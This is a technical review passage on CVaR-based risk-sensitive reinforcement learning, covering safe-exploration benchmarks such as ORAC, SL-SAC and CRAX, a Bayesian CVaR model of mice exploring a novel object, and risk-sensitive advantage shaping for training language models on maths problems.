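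The learner with an average-cost limit is a weak baseline here because it exceeded its own limit of 10, with an average cost of 15.5 in PointGoal1 and 19.7 in PointButton1. These results therefore don't show how a CVaR learner compares with an average-cost learner that stays within its limit.

ORAC's success in PointButton1 also depends on its settings. McCarthy and colleagues varied the amount of optimism and the number of cost critics at α = 0.5, mostly with four runs per setting. Only two of the eight settings, including the main one, kept the CVaR cost below 10. More optimism did not consistently raise or lower the cost. Subtracting 0.5, 1 and 1.5 standard deviations from the cost estimates gave CVaR costs of 14.3, 9.6 and 10.3. With three cost critics, ORAC's cost was 14.6, compared with 10.8 for WCSAC.

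ORAC's most favourable result comes from the same tests, at α = 0.25 with eight cost critics. It earned a reward of 12.7 with a CVaR cost of 8.2, while WCSAC earned 6.7 with a CVaR cost of 12.0. This could mean that optimism works better when more critics estimate epistemic uncertainty, but four runs are too few to be confident.

### Preparing a building for power cuts

CityLearn simulates the energy supply of a building over a month of 720 hourly steps. The learner earns more reward when it draws less electricity from the grid, and the cost measures how far the indoor temperature is from its target. The budget of 720 allows an average deviation of one degree per step. Power cuts affect about 10% of the steps, and a careful learner prepares for them by charging the battery.

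McCarthy and colleagues trained all the learners at α = 0.05, except for the one that limits the average cost.

| Measure | Average-cost learner | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −605.9 ± 8.3 | −1,417.6 ± 118.9 | −1,299.3 ± 57.4 |
| Average cost | 772.6 ± 15.2 | 623.3 ± 39.1 | 629.6 ± 17.6 |
| CVaR cost | 861.2 ± 27.0 | 699.7 ± 38.7 | 702.8 ± 25.9 |
| Share of outage steps with temperature violations | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.65 ± 0.03 |

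Both CVaR learners met the limit on average, but their spreads extend beyond 720, so some runs may have exceeded it. The reward ranges overlap slightly, but ORAC's advantage of 118 is nearly three standard errors if the spreads are standard deviations. This is stronger evidence than any reward difference in Safety-Gymnasium. Both CVaR learners earned much less reward than the average-cost learner, but that learner again exceeded its own limit.

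In the maze, a learner that avoids the short route never meets the guard again. Here, power cuts occur whatever the learner does, so even a cautious learner experiences them. Optimism can still help it discover a better way to use the battery.

McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC, like WCSAC, "does not guarantee safe exploration" and that it aims for a safe policy at deployment. ORAC had lower costs than WCSAC early in PointGoal1 training, but they measured these costs in separate tests of the learned policy. During training, the learner follows the shifted exploration policy, which may incur different costs. In the diabetes simulation, Keramati and colleagues instead counted severe episodes among the training episodes.

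### Tail costs during training

In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) criticise WCSAC for adjusting the weight of its cost penalty using the cost critic's estimate of the tail. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the weight stays too low and the learner keeps breaking the limit. Even a critic with a small overall error can misestimate the tail. The paper proves that the error in CVaR can be up to 1/√α times the root-mean-square error of the quantiles, or about 4.5 times at α = 0.05.

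SL-SAC adjusts the penalty weight using the CVaR of the costs in recent episodes rather than the critic's estimate. Suppose the budget is 25, and nine of the last ten episodes cost 15 while one cost 85. The average is 22, so a rule based on the average would lower the weight. At α = 0.2, the CVaR is the average of the worst fifth of the episodes, which is 50, so SL-SAC raises the weight. However, it reacts to a costly episode only after the episode has happened.

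SL-SAC also uses several reward critics and adds random noise to their updates so that they don't all converge on the same estimates. To measure the effect of risk aversion, Keswani and colleagues trained it at α = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.2. Lower values of α reduced the average cost during training. At α = 1, which limits only the average cost, the cost was often near or above the budget. Rewards remained competitive at all four values. Keswani and colleagues present these results as training curves and don't give totals for the harm avoided.

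This is evidence that a CVaR limit can reduce costs during training as well as the risk of the final policy. But lowering α with the same budget also limits the average cost more strictly. If the worst fifth of a policy's episodes averages 25, its overall average must be below 25 unless every episode has the same cost. An average-cost learner with a smaller budget might reduce training costs just as much. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to match the learners' average costs and then compare the tails of their cost distributions.

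Keswani and colleagues also compared SL-SAC with five other methods on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and five runs per method. SL-SAC had the lowest average test cost on seven tasks, including one tie. In PointGoal1, it earned a reward of 11.0 at an average cost of 16.9, while WCSAC earned only 5.5 at an average cost of 3.2. Two average-cost methods earned higher rewards, 15.0 and 16.4, and stayed within the budget. Because these results include only average costs, they do not show whether SL-SAC met its CVaR limit.

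In a driving simulator with random traffic, Keswani and colleagues set the budget at 0.1, which allows roughly one collision or departure from the road every ten episodes. No method stayed within this budget, although SL-SAC came closest.

### Limits met only at the end

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measures how far learners exceed the budget over the whole of training. The benchmark has eight robot tasks, some adapted from Safety-Gymnasium, each at three levels of difficulty. It runs on graphics processors, and in tests on three shared tasks its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. This speed made it practical to train each learner for 500 million steps and repeat the training ten times.

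Tomilin and colleagues tested seven constrained methods, all of which limit the average cost. CRAX therefore provides no evidence about CVaR methods, but it does show how much a table of final results can hide. Their measure of cumulative violation is

(1/(dT)) ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

where d is the budget of 25, T the length of training and C(t) the average cost of the current policy after t steps. Suppose a policy costs 75 per episode for the first tenth of training and 20 after that. It exceeds the budget by 50, or twice the budget, for a tenth of the time, so its cumulative violation is 0.2. A table of final costs would show only the 20.

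They calculated this measure for four methods on the easiest version of each task:

- PPOLag uses a price that rises and falls with the excess cost, much as WCSAC does.
- PPOPID also uses a price but adjusts it with a controller designed to reduce overshooting.
- P3O increases a penalty while the learner is breaking the limit.
- FOCOPS restricts how much each update can change the policy.

In the Humanoid Velocity task, a simulated human body has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods met the budget at the end of training, but PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O exceeded it earlier. P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the budget. FOCOPS stayed within the budget but barely learned the task.

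P3O also made the fastest progress on average across the eight tasks, so part of its speed may come from tolerating high costs early on. However, learning quickly does not always require more violations. FOCOPS was the most efficient method on three tasks and had fewer violations than P3O on at least two of them. On every task where PPOPID or PPOLag exceeded the budget, PPOPID exceeded it by less, though their final results were similar. The way an algorithm adjusts its Lagrange multiplier can therefore affect violations during training without much effect on the final policy.

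On Point Push and Point Circle, every method exceeded the budget noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the learner has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. On Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, no method exceeded the budget, but even a learner that ignored costs finished within it, so these tasks provide little evidence about safe exploration.

The measure uses costs from separate tests of the current policy, not the costs that the learner incurs while collecting data. The difference is probably small for these four methods, which learn from their current policy's actions, but it could be large for ORAC. The measure also uses the average cost, so it misses rare disasters. For example, a policy with a cost of 10 in 19 of 20 episodes and 200 in the other averages 19.5 and has a cumulative violation of zero. For a CVaR learner, one could replace C(t) with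 the CVaR of the costs in training episodes.

A simpler alternative to a CVaR limit is to lower the cost budget. In CRAX, PPOLag adapted reliably to budgets of 15, 25 and 35, so this can reduce an average-cost learner's overall costs. However, PPOLag lost much more reward when the budget fell by 10 than it gained when the budget rose by 10. A lower budget also does not distinguish between steady and erratic policies with the same average cost, and making that distinction is the main reason to use CVaR.

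Results from repeated training runs make the small differences between ORAC and WCSAC look even less certain. The 95% confidence interval around a final score, averaged over the tasks, was about ±40% of the mean with three runs and ±22% with five. On Point Push, it was still around ±30% with ten runs. General settings can matter just as much. Lowering the limit on the size of policy updates from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the Point Push rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81.

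### Restricting actions while the policy is learning

A different approach, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses conservative safety critics to check each action before the learner takes it. According to McCarthy and colleagues, the learner draws an action from its policy and compares a deliberately cautious estimate of the action's expected cost with the safety limit. If the estimate is too high, the learner draws another action.

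This treats uncertainty about cost in the opposite way from ORAC. In the earlier example with a budget of 5, two critics estimated a route's tail cost at 4 and 8. ORAC subtracted two standard deviations from their mean, got 2 and became more willing to explore the route. A learner that added the same margin would get 10 and reject the route, which would prevent a breach if the true cost were 8 but rule out a safe route if it were 4.

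Such a filter prevents harm only if the cautious estimates are high enough even for dangerous actions that the learner has never tried. At least one available action must also pass the test, since drawing again doesn't help if every action is unsafe. A robot that is already sliding towards an obstacle may have no safe action left, so the critic's estimates must be high for the earlier actions that lead to the slide.

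McCarthy and colleagues group this method with others that block unsafe actions or interrupt an episode before a violation. They say these methods rely on strong assumptions, such as prior knowledge of how the environment works or access to a safe policy or set of safe actions, and may make exploration too cautious in complex environments. Wagner and colleagues add that methods that look ahead to decide when to intervene typically need an accurate model of the environment.

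Caution can also block learning when it applies to the policy's updates instead of to single actions. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which the learner earns a reward for entering a second state, where one action is safe and the other may incur a cost. The best policy enters the state and takes the safe action. But if the learner still sometimes takes the unsafe action there, entering the state less often also reduces the expected cost.

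An algorithm that always reduces the cost as much as possible never makes the learner more likely to enter the second state. A learner that starts with a 50% chance of entering that state can therefore never earn more than half the best reward, even though a policy with full reward and no cost exists. Wagner and colleagues instead require each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction. This leaves room to make the unsafe action less likely while still visiting the second state. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that an idealised version reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward among policies with that cost. During training, the learner can still incur costs in the second state. They assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations cause no real harm.

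## A CVaR model of mice exploring a novel object

Caution can also keep a mouse away from a harmless unfamiliar object. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) models the behaviour of 26 mice with a planner that maximises CVaR. In the model, a mouse may be timid because it believes the object is dangerous or because it gives more weight to bad outcomes, but the data were not enough to distinguish these explanations.

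### Twenty-six mice and a harmless object

The recordings come from *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues, 2022). Each mouse first spent two days getting used to an open arena. The researchers then placed an unfamiliar object near one corner and filmed the mouse over four more days. The object gave no reward and did no harm.

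A visit begins when the mouse comes within 7 cm of the object. In a cautious, or "tail-behind", visit, the mouse's nose stays closer to the object than its tail throughout. In a confident, or "tail-exposed", visit, the tail is closer at some point. Every mouse made cautious visits in the first ten minutes, but after that their behaviour diverged. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated at 0.87 with the time it spent there on the second, so the differences were not just noise.

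Shen and Dayan sorted the mice into three groups.

| Group | Mice | Behaviour after the first cautious visits |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Confident visits, which take up much time at first and less later |
| Intermediate | 5 | Confident visits, with no later decline |
| Timid | 9 | Only cautious visits, usually at a lower rate than before |

The line between brave and intermediate is not sharp. In their reply to reviewers, Shen and Dayan report that eight of 11 brave mice showed a statistically reliable decline. (They count 11 brave mice there and in a later comparison, but 12 in the main text, which is the number that makes the groups add up to 26.)

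### Beliefs about danger

The model is a Bayes-adaptive decision process, in which the learner's state includes its beliefs as well as its position. When the learner plans, it considers what each action might teach it and how it would act on that knowledge later.

The model mouse starts in a "nest", which stands for everywhere away from the object. Before each visit it chooses a cautious or a confident approach, and can then stay at the object for two, three or four turns. It believes a predator may detect it there. If one does, the mouse escapes or dies, and death is more likely after a confident approach. No predator detected the real mice, so the danger exists only in the model mouse's beliefs.

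The chance of detection on turn τ of a visit is h_τ, which follows the recursion

h_τ = h_{τ−1} + (1 − h_{τ−1}) θ_τ

with θ₁ = 0, so the first turn is safe. Each θ adds some danger to what was there on the previous turn. With θ₂ = 0.1, θ₃ = 0.2 and θ₄ = 0.3:

- h₂ = 0 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.10
- h₃ = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.28
- h₄ = 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.496

The danger can only rise during a visit, as if a predator were gradually noticing the mouse. It returns to zero when the mouse goes back to the nest.

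The mouse doesn't know the θs, so it holds a Beta(a, b) distribution over each one, with mean a/(a + b). The parameters act as counts of imagined past detections (a) and imagined safe turns (b). A turn without detection adds 1 to b for that turn and for every earlier turn in the visit.

The larger this imagined record is, the more slowly the mouse learns. Suppose two mice start with a mean of 0.25 for θ₂. One has a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, so its belief carries the weight of two observations. After ten safe two-turn visits, its mean is 0.5/12, or about 0.04. The other has a = 25 and b = 75, and after the same ten visits its mean is still 25/110, or about 0.23. Shen and Dayan call the first belief flexible and the second inflexible.

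### A limited supply of curiosity

The mice had no external reason to approach the object, so the model gives them an intrinsic reward for exploring it. This reward comes from a pool G, which starts at G₀. On each turn at the object, the mouse receives a fraction ω of the pool, and the pool shrinks by that amount. The pool also refills by an amount f on every turn, up to the maximum G₀, as if the mouse were forgetting what it had learned or expected the object to change.

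For a confident visit, ω = 1.1/G₀, and for a cautious one it is 0.89 times that. The first reward from the pool is therefore 1.1 or about 0.98, whatever the value of G₀. A larger pool keeps the mouse eager for longer without making it more eager at the start. With G₀ = 10 and no refilling, ten confident turns reduce the pool to about 3.1. Once the pool is low, the mouse has to wait in the nest until another visit is worth the danger. This is how the model explains the drop in visits among both brave and timid mice.

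Shen and Dayan acknowledge that this is a shortcut. A fully Bayesian mouse would hold beliefs about possible rewards too, and its curiosity would follow from those beliefs. That would be much harder to compute.

### CVaR at every turn

The model uses nested CVaR, the step-by-step version from Trinh and colleagues' tree search. The value of a state s under beliefs b is

V(b,s) = max over a of { r(s) + γ min over ξ of Σ ξ(s′) T(s,a,s′) V(b′,s′) }

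where T is the probability of each next state averaged over the mouse's beliefs, and b′ is the belief after it sees that next state. The weights ξ can multiply any probability by up to 1/α, as long as the new probabilities still add up to 1. The minimum puts as much weight as allowed on the worst next states.

If detection is the worst thing that can happen on a turn, a mouse with α = 0.5 plans as if detection were twice as likely as it is. It also doubles the probability of dying once detected. With a 10% chance of detection and a 20% chance of failing to escape, the real risk of death is 2%, but the mouse plans as if it were 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%.

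As a simplified example of how this shortens visits, suppose each extra turn is worth 1 and detection means a loss of 3, counting death and escape together. The mouse stays for another turn if the expected loss from detection is below 1.

| Turn | Chance of detection | Cost at α = 1 | Cost at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.496 | 1.49 | 2.98 |

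The risk-neutral mouse stays for three turns, and the risk-averse one leaves after two.

### Short visits teach little about long ones

The two mice then collect different evidence. The α = 0.5 mouse's two-turn visits without detection drive θ₂ towards zero but leave θ₃ and θ₄ unchanged. The danger on the third turn therefore falls from 0.28 to 0.2 at best. The mouse treats that as 0.4, a loss of 1.2, so it still leaves after two turns, however many safe visits it has made. The risk-neutral mouse's three-turn visits drive both θ₂ and θ₃ towards zero. The danger on its fourth turn approaches 0.3, a loss of 0.9, so it eventually stays for four turns.

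Shen and Dayan call this "self-censoring". Staying longer would change the timid mouse's belief, but its present belief gives it no reason to stay, so it never gathers the missing evidence. The CVaR learner in the guarded maze, by contrast, took the safe route many times but ignored the results.

The fitted model produces this outcome because timid mice have inflexible beliefs, so even θ₂ falls slowly, a low α makes the remaining danger look worse, and the exploration pool runs down before the mouse is confident enough to stay longer. The model also plans only five steps ahead, roughly the length of one visit, so it accounts for little of the benefit that an extra turn now would bring to later visits. This may make self-censoring more common than it would be with a longer horizon.

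Shen and Dayan predict that even the timid mice would eventually approach confidently, because each safe visit lowers the estimated danger. The recursion supports this for short visits, since a confident posture carries no extra penalty once detection on the second turn seems almost impossible. But the example shows that visits need not become longer.

Caution had no benefit in this experiment because the object was harmless. If there had been a predator, the timid mice would have exposed themselves to fewer attacks while learning, which matters because a mouse may not survive its first attack. A policy that looks far too timid for this arena could be a good one where predators usually kill the mice they detect.

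### Nine parameters for four or five numbers

To fit the model, Shen and Dayan simulated it with many parameter values and kept the values that produced behaviour closest to each mouse's. Each mouse has nine parameters: α, G₀, the refill rate f, and a mean and a standard deviation for each of three θs. They compared the simulations with five summary numbers for a brave mouse and four for the others. The five are the times of the two changes in the mouse's behaviour, its average visit length before and after the first change, and the ratio of its visit rates before and after the second.

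The simulations reproduce most of the differences between the mice. Their main failures follow from the model's design. In the model, visits can get longer but not shorter, although a few mice shortened theirs. Visits also cannot become more frequent from one phase to the next, so if an intermediate mouse visited more often after becoming confident, Shen and Dayan fitted it as if its rate had stayed the same. The model also has no consistent time scale. Two turns count as one minute in timing changes in behaviour, but a two-turn visit counts as 0.75 seconds and a four-turn visit as 3.75 seconds.

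All groups start with similar beliefs about the second turn. The average fitted mean of θ₂ is 0.28 for timid mice, 0.26 for intermediate ones and 0.22 for brave ones, which fits the caution they all showed at first. The groups differ more in their beliefs about longer visits. Timid mice have higher means for θ₃ and θ₄ than brave mice, and their beliefs are less flexible. They also tend to have a lower α. Among brave mice, a larger G₀ goes with a later drop in visits, and a higher f goes with shorter waits in the nest.

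Shen and Dayan tested the fitting method by simulating behaviour from the best-fitting parameters of all 26 mice and trying to recover those parameters. The method keeps 100 parameter sets for each mouse, and the closest of these matched the true values fairly well, with a score of at least 0.72, where 1 is perfect. But this is a lenient test, because someone fitting a real mouse would not know which set was closest.

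The average of the retained sets better shows what we can learn about a real animal with this method. Using this average, Shen and Dayan recovered G₀, f and the flexibility of θ₂ well. R² was below zero for α and the mean of θ₂, so those estimates were worse than assigning every mouse the group average. The fitted values of α therefore can't support the conclusion that timid mice are more risk-averse.

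### Pessimism or risk aversion?

The two explanations can produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose one mouse is risk-neutral but pessimistic, with a = 1 and b = 4 for θ₂, so it expects detection on the second turn with probability 0.2. Another has α = 0.5 and a less pessimistic belief, with a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, so it expects detection with probability 0.1 but doubles this to 0.2 when it plans.

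After n safe two-turn visits, the first mouse's estimate is 1/(5 + n). The second mouse's is 0.5/(5 + n), which it doubles to 1/(5 + n). They match after every safe visit, and no amount of watching them with a harmless object would show which is which. (The example leaves out the chance of escape, which α also distorts.)

The fits show the same trade-off, with each mouse's retained parameter sets combining either a low α with optimistic beliefs or a higher α with pessimistic ones. When Shen and Dayan fixed α at 1 for every mouse, the model fitted the full range of behaviour equally well. But if all mice shared the same beliefs and differed only in α, the model could not produce a mouse that moves from two-turn to three-turn visits and stops there. Lowering α for a mouse that goes on to four turns only delays the change or, if α is low enough, prevents it. Explaining the data with this model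 therefore requires mice to differ in their beliefs, but not in their risk aversion.

The two mice would respond differently to a real danger. After ten safe visits, a single detection on the second turn would raise the pessimist's estimate to 2/16 = 0.125. The risk-averse mouse's estimate would be 1.5/16, which it would double to about 0.19. If detection really happened on 10% of second turns, both mice's estimates would eventually approach 0.1, but the risk-averse mouse would still act as if the probability were 0.2.

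Shen and Dayan point out that risk aversion continues to affect behaviour after learning has finished, and they propose testing mice in a series of environments. The calculation above suggests that some of these environments need a small but lasting risk, such as an occasional puff of air, because CVaR has nothing to magnify if the risk falls to zero. The experimenter would have to let each mouse learn the risk thoroughly and then measure how much caution remained. A mouse's α should be similar across the environments, even if its initial beliefs about them differ.

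An existing comparison casts doubt on reading α as a stable trait. Akiti and colleagues familiarized another nine mice with the object before placing it in the arena. Eight of them behaved like brave mice and one like an intermediate mouse. Shen and Dayan compared them with the 11 brave mice that had never seen the object, and found that familiarity was associated with lower estimates of danger, a smaller exploration pool and a higher α. Familiarity should change a mouse's beliefs but not its temperament. The comparison also left out the timid and intermediate mice from the first experiment, which should, if anything, have given the remaining brave mice the higher α. Most likely, the fitted α partly reflects the change in belief.

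### Two explanations of avoidance

Akiti and colleagues explain the same behaviour without planning. Their model learns to predict threat from experience, much as an ordinary reinforcement learner updates the value of a state. A striking new object receives a default threat value as soon as the mouse reaches it. Over the next few visits, the mouse comes to predict the threat before reaching the object, so the approach itself begins to seem threatening. Because nothing bad happens, the default value then fades. If the prediction crosses a threshold before the value has faded, the mouse starts avoiding the object and stops learning that it is safe. Uncertainty about the threat explains why all mice begin cautiously.

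In both models, a mouse can get stuck avoiding the object. In Akiti and colleagues' model, a timid mouse's predicted threat rises over the first visits, whereas in Shen and Dayan's, the estimated danger only falls, and the mouse withdraws because its curiosity falls faster. Shen and Dayan's model also covers the length and frequency of visits and explains why timid mice still return occasionally, which the other model does not address.

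Akiti and colleagues have the stronger biological evidence. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a brain region involved in avoiding threats. Across 15 mice, those with a stronger dopamine response spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. In a separate experiment, the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that project there in 17 mice and gave 17 others a sham operation. The mice without these neurons spent more time near the object and made more confident visits. Shen and Dayan suggest that this dopamine signal might set the initial belief about danger or the cost of meeting a threat, but they have not tested either idea.

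In the reviews published with the paper, one reviewer objected that the fit could not separate initial beliefs from risk aversion and that the model's link to the brain was unclear. Shen and Dayan responded to the first point by changing the abstract to call the brave mice only "potentially" more risk-neutral. Another reviewer argued that many models could explain such simple behaviour and that this one should count as a hypothesis. Shen and Dayan replied that they knew of no other model of risk-sensitive exploration to compare it with, and that Akiti and colleagues' model covers fewer features of the behaviour. They also accepted that a mouse could produce the same actions from a ready-made habit, without calculating probabilities. A third reviewer doubted that dividing behaviour into a few phases would work in more complex environments.

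### One CVaR for ignorance and chance

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) had already combined CVaR with Bayes-adaptive planning in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*. They optimise the CVaR of the total return for a learner with a probability distribution over possible environments. They show that the resulting policy is averse to both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so the learner does not need a separate penalty for each.

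Uncertainty about the probability of a loss can lower the CVaR without changing the mean. Suppose the learner must play ten rounds of the gamble that pays 2 or −4, and thinks the probability of −4 is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01. The average probability is 0.055, and the mean total is 16.7. If the learner knew that the probability was exactly 0.055, the mean would be the same and the CVaR at α = 0.2 would be about 10.5. With the uncertainty, the CVaR is about 8.7, because the worst fifth of totals comes mostly from the less favourable environment, where losses are more likely on every play.

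On a single play, the two cases would have the same CVaR, because only the average probability of a −4 matters. Ignorance adds risk when the same unknown probability affects several outcomes. A Bayes-adaptive learner that is free to stop can limit this risk by quitting if too many early results are bad.

Rigter and colleagues turn the problem into a game between the learner and an opponent that makes bad outcomes more likely. They solve the game approximately with Monte Carlo tree search and Bayesian optimisation, which finds good settings in few trials. They report much better results than their baselines.

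They use the CVaR of the total return and Shen and Dayan use nested CVaR, so the same α can mean different degrees of caution in the two models. Nested CVaR was more pessimistic for two plays of the gamble. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024) find the opposite in a single round of the balloon task, in which a person earns more with each pump but loses everything if the balloon bursts. Fixing the level of risk at the first choice leads to more caution in that task than applying it again at every step. They also find that risk preferences and initial beliefs interact when the task is repeated.

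*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR only to the learner's uncertainty about the transition probabilities. For each possible set of probabilities, the learner takes the ordinary average over next states. It then takes the CVaR of these averages over its beliefs about which set is true. In the example, the average value of one play is 1.4 if the −4 has a probability of 0.1 and 1.94 if it has a probability of 0.01. The probability is 0.1 throughout the worst fifth of the learner's beliefs, so it values the play at 1.4, compared with 1.67 for a risk-neutral learner. This gap shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n observations. A mouse with this objective would lose its risk aversion as it learned, even if the danger were lasting, so the proposed experiment would not distinguish it from a mouse that had started out pessimistic.

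## Risk-seeking and risk-averse training of language models to reason

CVaR leads to different behaviour depending on whether it applies to outcomes or to beliefs. The choice of distribution also matters when training language models to reason, where two groups proposed opposite attitudes to risk for the same purpose. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a risk-seeking objective, while *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a risk-averse one. Both papers report more exploration and more solved problems than with the average reward.

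### Pass@k and the narrowing of solutions

In this kind of training, the model receives a problem with a known answer, usually in mathematics, and writes several solutions. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer only wastes computing time, so these experiments provide evidence about exploration but not about safety.

The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the average reward of a problem's solutions from each solution's reward to get that solution's advantage, then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the right ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, much as ties removed the gradient in the guarded maze.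 The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but Jiang and colleagues do not.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem the model solves with probability ρ, it is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

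Real models show this pattern too. *Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Yue and colleagues in which the original model's pass@k overtook the trained model's once k was large enough. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised the average pass@1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 9.9% to 11.8% but lowered its pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%.

### Seeking risk among the answers to one prompt

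Jiang and colleagues calculate the entropic value of the rewards for each prompt, with a positive β, and average these values over prompts. Their algorithm, RS-GRPO, differs from GRPO only in the advantage, which becomes

(1/β) × ( exp(βr) / mean of exp(βr) − 1 )

where r is the reward of one solution and the mean covers all solutions to the same prompt. At β = 4, a single right solution among 16 has an advantage of 2.89, compared with 0.94 under the mean. If 14 of the 16 are right, a right solution's advantage falls from 0.125 to 0.035, and a wrong one's shrinks from −0.875 to −0.24.

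Jiang and colleagues argue that a pretrained model strongly favours certain solutions, so ordinary training can get stuck on a mediocre one. Suppose a model gives the best answer 1% of the time, a fairly good one 90% and a bad one 9%, with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. The average reward is 0.55, so the fairly good answer is slightly better than average. In the simple model they analyse, the size of each answer's update depends on its probability as well as its advantage. The fairly good answer therefore gains so much probability that the best answer becomes less likely.

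For a small update, the relative change in the best answer's probability is −0.032 times the learning rate under the mean objective. The multiplier is +0.003 at β = 4, +0.062 at β = 10 and +0.018 at β = 100. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in general, a large enough β always raises the best answer's probability, but an even larger one slows progress. They also tested this on a bandit with 100 actions, starting the policy near an action worth 0.6. Learners with β below 4 stayed there, while those with β of 4 or more found the action worth 1.

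But the trap in this bandit requires a reward between the best and the worst, so it does not arise on a single maths prompt where every answer earns either 0 or 1. There, a small step along the exact gradient of the mean reward cannot lower the total probability of the right answers.

### Seeking risk within a prompt is aversion across problems

With right-or-wrong rewards, the entropic objective depends on a prompt only through its success rate ρ. The average of exp(βr) is 1 − ρ + ρe^β, so the objective for that prompt is

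F(ρ) = (1/β) log(1 + ρ(e^β − 1))

and its derivative is

F′(ρ) = (e^β − 1) / ( β(1 + ρ(e^β − 1)) )

At β = 4, the derivative is 13.4/(1 + 53.6ρ), which is about 8.7 at a success rate of 1% and 0.27 at 90%. An improvement of one percentage point therefore counts 32 times as much on the harder problem.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that this interpretation of the gradient applies to a broad class of algorithms with right-or-wrong rewards. With many samples per prompt, each algorithm follows the ordinary gradient of ρ multiplied by F′(ρ), for some function F. For pass@k, the weight F′(ρ) is k(1 − ρ)^(k−1). The table compares several objectives.

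| Success rate | Mean | Entropic, β = 2 | Entropic, β = 4 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3.00 | 8.72 | 3.88 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.95 | 2.11 | 2.92 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.004 |

These objectives all favour the same answers for any one prompt, but they differ in how much each prompt influences the update. A positive β gives harder prompts more influence.

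A learner averse to risk across problems would do the same. Suppose one policy always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the entropic objective at β = 4 is 0.5 for the first policy and 0.83 for the second. A learner averse to risk across problems would also prefer the second policy, because the success rate on the worst half of the problems is 50% under that policy and 0 under the first. Seeking risk among the answers to each prompt makes F concave in ρ, and concavity is the usual mathematical form of risk aversion.

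Jiang and colleagues' explanation of their maths results agrees with this derivation. They point out that a larger β moves the peak in the total size of a prompt's advantages towards harder prompts. Under the mean, the peak is at a success rate of 50%. By the formula above, it is at 1/(1 + e^(β/2)), or about 12% at β = 4.

In practice, the effect is weaker than a factor of 8.7. With 16 solutions per problem, a problem with a 1% success rate yields no right answer 85% of the time, and then it has no influence. When exactly one solution is right, the observed success rate is 1/16, where the weight is only 3.1.

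### What RS-GRPO achieved

Jiang and colleagues trained five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of competition maths problems. They sampled 1,024 solutions per problem, or 32 per problem for the largest set. The table gives average scores in percent for some of the training runs.

| Model and training set | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, RS-GRPO | Pass@32, untrained | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, RS-GRPO |
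|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, deepmath103k | 21.4 | 21.3 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, deepmath103k | 26.6 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dapo17k | 24.5 | 26.4 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math12k | 23.7 | 24.8 | 28.7 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, math12k | 27.7 | 30.3 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by 1.6 to 5 points over GRPO, and it usually improved pass@1 too, with almost no loss otherwise. For several of these models, GRPO fell below the untrained version at k above 256, while RS-GRPO stayed above it. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, even RS-GRPO did not beat the untrained model at high k. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from the starting point in those cases.

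RS-GRPO solves more of the hardest problems than GRPO but makes a few more mistakes on easy ones, as expected from the weights. Across five of the test sets, 8% of problems went from no right answers under GRPO to a success rate of up to 40% under RS-GRPO, while 3% moved the other way. Another 3% fell from a perfect success rate to between 60% and 100%, and 1% rose from that range to perfect.

Jiang and colleagues also found more distinct final answers per problem and took this as a sign of more diverse reasoning. But if a problem has only one right answer, the additional ones are wrong. They may reflect a wider search, but they are not evidence that the model can solve the problem in more ways.

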